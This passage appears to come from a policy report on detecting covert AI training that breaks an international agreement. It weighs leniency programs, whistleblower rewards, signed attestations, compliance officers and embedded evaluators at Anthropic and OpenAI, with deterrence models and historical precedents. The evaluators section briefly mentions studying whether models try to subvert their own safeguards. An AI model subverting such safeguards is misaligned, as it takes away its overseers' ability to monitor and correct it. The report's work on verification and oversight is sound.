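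Before choosing prices, a pair could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. In three of the four main versions of the game, the authority had a 10% chance of discovering an unreported cartel in each period, and if it did, it fined both members 200 points. Under leniency, a player who reported the cartel alone paid nothing, and if both reported at the same time, each paid 100. In the reward version, a player who reported alone also received the partner's fine.

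| Rules | Pairs in a cartel, average per period | Chance that a member reported a cartel in a given period |
|---|---|---|
| No antitrust law | 96% | Reporting not possible |
| Fines only | 58% | 9% |
| Fines and leniency | 26% | 51% |
| Fines and a reward | 23% | 94% |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone. But the cartels that did form were more stable, and average prices were no lower than with no law. Only the reward brought prices down to the competitive level.

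Under leniency, 70% of the players who undercut their partners also reported them in secret, to protect their profit from undercutting. The simple model leaves out this motive, which may be weaker in a covert AI project because breaking an agreement with a partner does not always bring an immediate gain there.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), a later experiment, found that a high fine combined with leniency strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them itself, because the players mainly feared that others would report them. This would be encouraging for detecting hidden data centers, which inspectors may have little chance of finding themselves. But the players were strangers who could not freely threaten or reassure each other, and real companies seem to confess mostly when they already fear an investigation.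 The evidence from real cartels should probably count for more than this experiment.

### Why applications fell

Lapenta reports that leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. They have partly recovered since. The OECD's yearly growth rates, which leave out the United States, include a rise of 58% in 2023 and a fall of 20% in 2024. Compounding all the yearly rates since 2015 puts applications in 2024 about 37% below their 2015 level.

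One likely reason is that immunity from fines does not stop victims from suing. A company that has confessed seldom appeals, so the finding against it becomes final early, making it an easy first target for lawsuits. When researchers allowed damages claims in a laboratory game, leniency applications dropped, though the difference was not statistically significant. Damages cannot be the whole explanation, since Lapenta notes a similar decline in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed. Companies also worry about their reputation and criminal charges, according to a French study summarized in LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026).

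Governments disagree about how much of these costs to remove. The UK's competition authority has proposed full immunity from private damages for the first company to confess. Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026) reports that the European Commission firmly opposes the idea. It also reports that the Commission's cartel chief said Asian companies had begun applying for leniency again after several years without an application.

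Another possible cause is that authorities came to rely on confessions and did less investigating of their own, so companies had less to fear from staying silent. The Commission now puts more effort into screening markets for suspicious behavior. An AI inspectorate would have the same reason to keep inspecting sites at random, even while it was receiving confessions.

### Several AI companies

Suppose three AI companies secretly pool their chips to train a model above a compute cap. With the numbers used above, each company would do better to confess once it thought that each of its two partners had about a 9% chance of confessing. Companies that compete for the same customers and engineers may well distrust each other that much.

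A company could also exploit leniency by confessing once it had a copy of the finished model, then keeping that copy while its partners lost theirs. The agreement should therefore grant immunity only to a company that hands over the model, though inspectors could hardly be sure that no copy remained.

A prohibited training run gives its participants less time to fall out than a cartel does. Cartels in an earlier sample by Zhou lasted nearly eight years on average, while the training run in the example above takes 72 days. Suppose a partner has a 25% chance of confessing over the whole run, spread evenly. At the start, this is above the 17% threshold, so the other company should confess. With 24 days left, the remaining chance is only 9%, so it should stay silent. Granting full immunity only for confessions made before training ends, and a reduced penalty for later ones, would give companies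 a reason to confess early while keeping an incentive to report a finished model.

### A developer and its chip supplier

A supplier that knowingly sells chips for a hidden cluster has much less to gain than the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the supplier earns $150 million from the sale, the project is worth $2 billion to the developer, each would be fined $1 billion, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the site without a confession. The supplier then does better by confessing once it thinks the developer is 5% likely to confess, while the developer does better by staying silent until it thinks the supplier is 66% likely to.

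The developer could pay the supplier not to confess. If the supplier put the chance of a confession at 20%, it would need to earn $350 million to stay silent, so the developer would have to add $200 million to the price. Leniency would then make the violation more expensive even if nobody confessed. The developer could spend less by buying through a middleman and never telling the supplier what the chips are for. The supplier would then have nothing to confess, and the inspectorate would have to rely on one of the supplier's employees finding the order odd and reporting it.

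When there are only two participants, excluding ringleaders from immunity can remove the threat of confession. The 1993 text of the Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* denies automatic immunity to a company that forced others to take part or was clearly the leader. If a similar rule meant that the developer could never obtain immunity, the supplier would have no reason to fear its confession. With q at zero, the supplier would expect to gain $150 million and lose $100 million, so it would stay silent. Bigoni and colleagues found that excluding ringleaders did not weaken deterrence in their game, but they call this result very preliminary. An AI agreement would do better to let every participant seek leniency and make ringleaders give up more.

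### Two states

Two states might also break an agreement together, for example if one hosts a hidden cluster for the other. The host could then confess first. But states may value a covert project far more than any penalty, and at V = 300 a participant stays silent unless it thinks its partner is at least 74% likely to confess. Confessing would also damage an alliance that may matter more to the host than the agreement.

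The host might not believe a promise of immunity either. An American company can rely on a published policy that the Justice Department has applied for decades, and can go to court if the department breaks its word. An inspectorate could waive the penalties in its own agreement, but other governments could still impose export controls or sanctions on a state that had admitted cheating. Iraq's admissions in 1995 did not end the sanctions against it.

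A treaty could make immunity automatic rather than subject to a council vote, since companies used the American program so little while prosecutors had discretion. The parties could also promise not to punish the confessing state individually. A state could ask about the consequences before admitting anything, just as companies in Europe may discuss a possible application without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). A state that distrusted its rivals would probably still prefer to close the site quietly. That would end the violation, but the inspectorate would never learn how far the work had gone.

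### Individuals inside one organization

A company or government that runs a project alone has no partner that might confess first. Its employees can still race one another to confess if the agreement offers them leniency too. The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* (1994) applies to people who approach the department on their own behalf, without their employer.

Leniency would matter most to people who understand a violation because they helped commit it, such as the engineer who restarted training from saved weights or the manager who removed a bad test result. Protection against retaliation for reporting would not by itself clear them of their part in the violation. If a project has 24 participants and the model's numbers apply to each, a participant is no longer better off staying silent once she thinks each of the other 23 has a 0.8% chance of confessing.

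The company might also hurry to confess before its staff report it. *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, a newsletter from the law firm A&O Shearman, makes this argument about antitrust, where the US government paid its first whistleblower award in January 2026. For this incentive to work in AI, the company would have to lose its claim to full immunity once an employee had reported it.

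Changes to the American policy in 2022 show how such incentives can weaken. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Leniency is in decline… isn’t it?*, they require companies to report "promptly", which they don't define, and reduce the protection for individual employees under most leniency applications. An engineer who cannot tell whether her employer's confession would cover her has reason to go to the authorities alone, but also to help her employer keep the secret.

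Leniency offers little to an engineer in a covert state project, because the government that could prosecute her for taking part is the one that ordered the work. If the model counted her government's punishment for confessing as a loss of 50, she would do better to stay silent unless she thought a colleague was more than 58% likely to confess. If she expected no penalty for taking part, she would always do better to stay silent. Immunity would help her mainly after she had left, because the country that gave her asylum might otherwise charge her for her work on the project.

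## Signed attestations and compliance officers inside AI developers

Leniency gives people who have already broken an agreement a reason to confess. An attestation is a signed personal statement that a declaration is true, with penalties if it is false. It could influence them earlier, while the declaration is still a draft.

In the example of one training run declared as three, the engineer knew that she had restarted from saved weights and the lawyer knew what the developer had declared, but neither knew both. The agreement could require the lawyer to attach a statement of where each run's starting weights came from, signed by the engineer who started it. The engineer would then read that the second run began from random weights and know that this was false. If she refused to sign, the lawyer would have to ask why, and two of the five employees would then understand the violation instead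 of one. If the same proportions held among GPT-4's 287 contributors, and each person who understood the violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would rise from 44% to 69%.

The engineer could also no longer keep quiet without lying. Suppose she puts the harm of a conviction for a false signature at 300, and the harm of refusing to sign, which might mean losing a promotion or her job, at 20. If she thinks inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the lie, the expected harm of signing is 30, so she is better off refusing. At 5% it is 15, so she signs. An attestation therefore works best where inspectors have other ways of catching the lie.

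Requiring signed attestations can also discourage reporting, because someone who has signed a false one has committed an offense and has more to lose by reporting the project it concealed.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley signatures changed

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose former chief executives denied knowing about the frauds. The act requires each public company's chief executive and finance chief to sign its quarterly and annual reports.

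Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must state that they have read the company's financial report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in those controls. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act is willful. Since no officer can check everything, many companies have lower-level managers sign similar statements first.

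The best example of a signature troubling an insider comes from the hospital company HealthSouth. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, balked at certifying false accounts in August 2002 but eventually signed. The following March he went to prosecutors. He pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed. He blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Having to sign seems to have helped push Smith to confess, but his prison sentence and Scrushy's acquittal would give other finance chiefs little encouragement to do the same.

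Evidence on whether the certifications made reporting more honest is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that investors barely reacted to whether a company's leaders certified. But Beverly Hirtle found that bank holding companies' share prices rose when their chief executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks especially hard to judge.

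Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that manipulation of accounting estimates grew until 2002 and then declined, but that companies increasingly reached their profit targets by changing real decisions, such as cutting research spending. The certifications were introduced alongside stricter audits and much public anger, so they may not have caused the decline. AI developers might similarly shift to other methods. If engineers had to sign only for the computing used in training, a developer might move some of the work into a stage that nobody signs for.

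Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If 4,000 companies each file four reports a year with two signatures per report, they produce 640,000 signatures in 20 years, so even 60 prosecutions would be about one per 10,000 signatures. Prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report was false, and officers can usually say they relied on their staff. Before it collapsed in 2008, the bank Lehman Brothers used a misleading transaction to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. A court-appointed examiner found grounds for claims against the chief executive and three finance chiefs who had certified its reports, but no prosecutor charged them.

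### Who pays, who can dismiss and who gets the findings

A signer is more likely to ask questions if someone nearby might check the answers. American regulators and companies already use several kinds of embedded person for this:

| Role | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | The company | The company | Its managers or board, and an outside body only where a law requires it |
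| Monitor after a legal settlement | The company | The company only with the government's agreement | The government agency that made the settlement, and the company |
| Resident inspector at a nuclear plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), largely from fees that plants pay | The NRC | The NRC |

**Compliance officers.** OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of legal or policy violations, according to the company's background on its Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI added an anonymous phone line in April 2024. The policy confirms that employees may also go to government agencies, but everyone who handles an internal report works for the company.

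A law can require compliance officers to report to outsiders. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and must not tell the customer. In 2014 the Treasury fined the former compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram $1 million for his own failures, though he later settled for $250,000. An AI agreement could similarly require a developer's compliance officer to report suspected violations to the inspectorate without telling her managers, and make her personally liable if she failed to report them.

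Settlement monitors are a rare precedent for placing people inside a company who report to a foreign government. In 2018 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which had broken US export controls and then lied about it, agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. It also had to accept, for ten years, a team of compliance coordinators whom the US Commerce Department chose and supervised. ZTE had little choice, because the department had cut it off from American parts. China accepted the arrangement for one company in serious trouble, which is weak evidence that it would accept similar monitors at all its AI developers.

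A monitor's findings may also stay secret. After a 2012 settlement over money laundering, a monitor at the British bank HSBC reported to the US Justice Department. A judge ordered the release of one report, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017.

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Plants must give the inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and may not warn workers that an inspector is coming. Workers can speak to the inspectors without asking their managers.

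These inspectors still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that over several years acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The operator had told the NRC in writing that its own inspections of the lid were adequate. The operator later paid $28 million, and juries convicted two of its engineers of making false statements.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

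On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the evaluators would check whether companies kept to their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow development verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it immediately. Koch and his co-authors recall that OpenAI's Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" the same day and pledged to match it.

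CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from October 15, reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague.

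These terms differ markedly from those under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could then veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. With much more access, METR could contradict the company on an important point. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

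OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own safeguards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will review tests of models' alignment, or whether they behave as their developers intend. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

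| Arrangement | What the outsiders can learn | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what its risk assessment staff know | Redactions in agreed categories |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Publication, which needs its approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Which staff may talk freely, and redactions |
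| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests over six weeks | Team members, further access, redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

The rules on conversations matter most for insider reports. Apollo Research must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, even if the employee approaches Apollo first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. An engineer who wanted to report a violation to Apollo would therefore reveal herself to her employer, which had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they told outsiders. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

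Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to say publicly that OpenAI declined an attestation and to explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then learn something from a refusal, though not what the employee had said. Because the company makes the attestation, no particular person has to answer for it.

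Companies have real reasons for such limits. They worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, published by The Indian Express. But companies also choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have other reasons to please them. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI.

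Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection remains fair after October, because METR's right to publish comes from an agreement with Anthropic, not from a law. Legal authority alone isn't sufficient. In 2010, the bank regulator's examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices but did not follow them up properly. The scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' consent broke six years later.

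### The deadlines in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3, administration officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and announced dates, which CNA reports:

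- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls are to be in place, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

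OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An external auditor could learn whether a company's controls work, and a board committee could learn whether its managers have kept their promises. But the company hires the auditor, and the milestones don't require anyone to give the findings to a government or the public.

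None of these people reports to a foreign government or an international body. China can read what METR publishes about Anthropic, but it cannot ask METR to check anything, and Anthropic may redact the details China would most want. The United States gets even less information about Chinese developers. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a developer.

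### An attestation for an AI agreement

The agreement could require signatures from the people who did the work as well as from their leaders:

| Signer | What she states | When she signs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in charge of a training run | Where the starting weights came from, which chips the run used and for how long | At the start, every 30 days and at the end |
| Cluster manager | The declaration includes every large job on the cluster | Every 30 days |
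| Head of safety testing | The declared results include the worst ones, and the tested model is the one in use | Before release or large-scale internal use |
| Chief executive | She has questioned the other signers and knows of no undeclared cluster or run | Every quarter |
| Senior official responsible for government AI work | The state neither runs nor hosts an undeclared project, as far as she can establish | Every quarter |

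Quarterly signatures alone would be too infrequent, because a 72-day training run could begin and end between two of them. For the second run in the example, which lasted 24 days, the engineer might have to sign this statement on the first day: "I started this run today from random weights. It does not continue any earlier run." To hide that the run continued an earlier one, the developer would have to get her to lie before it had used any computing on the run.

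The signed form should go directly to the inspectorate. If a signer refused, or the developer replaced her shortly before a signature was due, inspectors would ask to meet her. Her missing signature would be enough to prompt the meeting, so she would not have to accuse anyone or disclose a secret. Any signer could withdraw or correct a statement during the regular private visits that Baker and colleagues propose. Corrections within 30 days should carry no penalty, so that someone who signed under pressure could still change her mind.

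Signed attestations would be less effective when a state is the one cheating, because the courts that would punish a false signature belong to the government that ordered it. Soviet officials, for example, denied their country's biological weapons program, knowing the denial was false. Staff at a hidden site would have no declaration to sign. The agreement could also require everyone who works at a declared site to attest that they know of no undeclared ones, but a state could order them to sign anyway. Other parties to the agreement might deny visas and jobs to people caught signing false statements, which would matter to researchers who hope to work abroad.

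### Whether the signatures would be more than paperwork

Signing a form does not by itself seem to make people more honest. A well-known 2012 study reported that people cheated less if they signed at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the study in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

Signed attestations give inspectors stronger evidence when employees are more likely to refuse to sign a false one. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a developer is cheating, and that five employees who would know have all signed. If each had a 30% chance of refusing to sign a false attestation, independently of the others, the signatures should lower the estimate to about 4%. If each had only a 2% chance of refusing, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

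Broad statements are especially likely to become routine. A chief executive who signs "to the best of my knowledge" has a reason to know little, and the more subordinates sign beneath her, the easier it is for her to blame them. In the two prosecutions described here, Scrushy escaped conviction over a general certification of his company's accounts, while the Davis-Besse engineers were convicted of giving specific false answers about inspections they knew well. Two cases prove little, but an engineer's statement about one run would probably be easier to test in court than a chief executive's statement about a whole company.

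Embedded evaluators could test the statements long before any trial. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and signed statements would give them a list of claims to check. If a developer filed 200 statements and three were false, an evaluator who checked a random fifth of them would have about a 50% chance of checking at least one false statement. The evaluator would still have to recognize it as false and be free to tell the inspectorate, which no current arrangement provides for.

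Inspectors could also test whether signers read the forms. With the developer's consent, they could put a few deliberate errors into the drafts, such as a wrong start date, and count how many the signers corrected. If people signed without correcting most of the errors, inspectors would know to give the other signatures little weight.

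## How far the threat of a report would deter firms and states

Bounties, leniency and signed attestations can make insiders more likely to expose a violation, but they would do more good if the prospect of exposure prevented the violation. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower program could deter states, which might otherwise benefit from their rivals' restraint without holding back themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis of AI verification covers detection but not what response would deter a violator.

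### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a violator gains G if nobody detects the violation, and gains nothing and loses S if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dS on average, which is negative when d exceeds G/(G + S).

With G = 10 and S = 5, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 67%. If the penalty rises to 40, the threshold falls to 20%. In the earlier example of a project that automation had shrunk to 24 people, the chance of at least one report was about 21%. If inspectors confirmed every report, reports alone would be just enough to deter that project at the higher penalty, but far from enough at the lower one.

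A decisive lead in AI could be worth far more than the profit from an ordinary fraud. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that major powers treat a rival's progress toward superintelligence as an existential threat, meaning they could lose their powers as states even if their people survived. For a government that thinks this way, winning would also prevent that loss, which adds to the gain from cheating (G). A lead could also grow by itself if better AI speeds up AI research.

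Doubts about success reduce G, the expected gain from a violation. If a government thinks its covert project has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth 1,000, G is only about 50. G may also be very small for training a model slightly above a compute cap.

Late detection is a further problem, because inspectors cannot take back everything a violator has gained. Engineers remember what they learned, and someone may have copied the model. If the violator keeps a share k of its gain after detection, the chance needed to deter it rises to G/((1 − k)G + S):

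| Gain (G) | Penalty (S) | Chance of detection needed if the violator keeps nothing | Chance needed if it keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 21% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, the violator keeps 300 and pays 40, so it would cheat even if it were certain that inspectors would catch it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents an economic model in which two countries agree to stop advancing their AI, but the one that is behind secretly continues. The leader stays paused until it has detected the cheating and put its response into effect, or until the agreed pause ends. Suppose the follower starts eight months behind and closes the gap by one month every month. If detection takes four months and the response another two, the follower ends up only two months behind. A report that cut detection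 to one month would leave it five months behind, which is still better for it than staying eight months behind by complying.

Insider reports can shorten the time it takes governments to learn of a violation, but not the time they then take to agree on what the report means and what to do about it. A 1989 US assessment of verification for START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation, listed judging the strategic significance of cheating and taking timely countermeasures as tasks separate from collecting information.

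### What reporting programs have done to corporate fraud

It is hard to measure how much fraud the SEC's whistleblower program prevents, because it began to cover all public US companies at almost the same time. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses older state laws to identify a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia paid whistleblowers for exposing fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. The SEC program therefore increased the risk of being reported less for companies already covered by such state laws than for other companies.

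After 2011, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to those that already faced a state law. Berger and Lee also estimate that the state laws had reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and by more where rewards were larger. Lee had estimated a 7% reduction from the state laws in an earlier thesis, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

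The main weakness of Berger and Lee's study is that it measures fraud with the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely managers are to have manipulated them. A lower score could mean less fraud or better-hidden fraud. Berger and Lee also leave the program's costs out of their assessment.

Two other studies also suggest a deterrent effect. Raleigh's *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (2024) found that executives and other insiders made smaller profits from buying shares, and made fewer sales before bad news, at the companies where the SEC program had raised the risk of whistleblowing most. In research presented in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Wiedman and Zhu looked for signs of manipulation in accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet turned into cash.

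These reductions leave most of the fraud in place. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that 11.2% of large public US companies are engaged in fraud. A 17% reduction, the middle of their range, would lower that to 9.3%. That would help a regulator overseeing thousands of companies. But only a few developers and states could train the most advanced models, and one undeterred violator among them might defeat the purpose of an agreement.

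The largest effects come from health care. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) studied four groups of successful whistleblower cases, brought under the False Claims Act, about overbilling of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people. The cases settled for $1.9 billion. Leder-Luis estimates that over the five years after the lawsuits began, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less on the kinds of care involved than it otherwise would have, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitutes. The whole False Claims Act program cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018.

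Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits by combining similar kinds of care that no lawsuit had affected, including some whose spending had followed the same path in other years. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) is less enthusiastic about this method because the researcher can also adjust the choice of period, but it does not doubt the conclusion.

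A more serious limitation for an AI agreement is that Leder-Luis measured only what happened after someone had reported. He did not compare outcomes with and without the program, so he did not estimate how many people never committed fraud because they feared a report. He also chose some of the largest successful cases, which probably had larger effects than most.

*Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026) compared three ways of reducing improper Medicare payments for ambulance rides to dialysis. Civil cases, the type that whistleblowers bring, had no effect. Criminal cases reduced the payments by about 20%, and requiring a doctor to confirm medical need before Medicare paid reduced them by 68%. There were only 26 civil cases across 18 court districts, which may have been too few to deter companies. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI agreement should not rely on reports where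 it could require approval before a training run starts.

Companies can also respond to the threat of a report by moving the people who might make one. *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, a working paper by Lin, Song and Wang (2025), studied foreign companies with US operations between 2005 and 2015. Only those registered with the SEC came under its whistleblower program. After the program began, they reduced their US accounting staff by 7.0% relative to the unregistered companies, while their other US staff and their sales did not change significantly.

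The registered companies did this by hiring fewer accountants in the United States and more abroad. They were careful to keep the accountants they already had, especially senior ones, since a dismissed accountant would have less reason to stay loyal. The quality of their financial reports fell. An AI company could move its training engineers to a country that does not let them contact the inspectorate, so an agreement should protect AI companies' staff wherever they work.

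### What has happened to states after exposure

A court can enforce a fine against a company caught by the SEC, but the penalty for a state depends on what other governments choose to do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) lists sanctions, covert action against the government, limited strikes, invasion and an arms race among the possible responses. Iraq suffered nearly all of them between 1990 and 2003. It suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but planned to restart them once the sanctions ended, so the penalties seem to have postponed its ambitions without ending them.

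Few other states have been punished as severely. The United States and Britain responded to Vladimir Pasechnik's revelations about Soviet biological weapons with a private protest and long negotiations over visits. An Iranian exile group exposed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned, and left the treaty five years later.

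NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of past arms control policy, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Iraq was a clear exception, but it was much weaker than the United States. Punishing China or the United States would do far more damage to the other parties.

A government that expects no response has little reason to fear a report. Suppose the other parties respond to a confirmed violation with probability r, and otherwise let the violator keep its gain. The threat of a report then deters cheating only if d × r exceeds G/(G + S). If r is 50%, the 20% threshold rises to 40%, and the 67% threshold becomes impossible to reach. Agreeing on penalties in advance, for example through the deposits described earlier, could therefore do more to deter a state than doubling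 the number of reports would.

There is little direct evidence that fear of defectors changed what states did. The Soviet program told only a few employees what their work was for, but it would have needed the same secrecy to guard against foreign spies. Iraq made important admissions within days of Hussein Kamel's defection, which shows how much a government may fear what a senior insider knows once he has left. But the possibility of defections had not stopped Iraq from hiding its weapons programs for four years.

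### Why honest states may refuse to let others look

States can make cheating easier to detect by opening themselves to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman show in a formal model that if this openness had no other effect, two states could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would be no better off than without an agreement, because its rival would respond as soon as the cheating began, but insider reports seldom arrive that quickly.

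Openness also reveals information that helps an enemy. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The monitored state must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival would do better to attack. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement even though both would benefit from one.

Iraq obstructed some weapons inspections even after it had stopped its weapons programs. To confirm that it had stopped, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programs. The same office protected him personally, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction at these sites as a sign that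 it was hiding weapons. A government that complied with an AI agreement might likewise reject an insider channel to protect its secrets, so rejection would be weaker evidence of cheating than it appears.

The trade-off is milder for some weapons than for others. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a ship that took years to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft, since civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. Large data centers, like warships, are slow to build and hard to hide. The work inside them is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden jobs.

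Narrower monitoring can help. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized they could not accept the same at home. The treaty the two sides signed in 1987 allowed more limited access, including a sensor at a factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of others. Baker and colleagues' proposed limits on what insiders may disclose follow the same principle. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could do the monitoring and reveal only whether a state was complying. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that expect deception sometimes still accept intensive verification during domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leadership.

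### What secrecy costs the violator

The threat of a report can hinder a covert project even if nobody ever reports it. A sponsor who fears a report has to vet staff, use fewer of them and stop them from discussing their work with one another. Good engineers may fail the vetting, and a team that cannot ask another team why a run failed will take longer to fix it.

Suppose these precautions leave the violator worse off by C whether or not anyone detects the project. Cheating is then not worthwhile once d exceeds (G − C)/(G + S). With G = 10 and S = 5, a project with a 76% chance of detection without precautions would not be worth starting. If precautions cut that chance to 30% and C were 0, it would be worth starting. At a 30% chance of detection, C would have to exceed 5.5, over half of the gain, for the threat of a report to deter the project.

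Using fewer people may also protect the secret less than it seems, because the work takes longer. If each person has a 0.05% chance of reporting in any month, 240 people working for a year would produce at least one report about 76% of the time. If half as many people need two years, the chance is the same. Small teams often waste less effort, so the smaller team might need only 18 months, which would lower the chance to 66%. Automation helps the violator more because it reduces the total human work.

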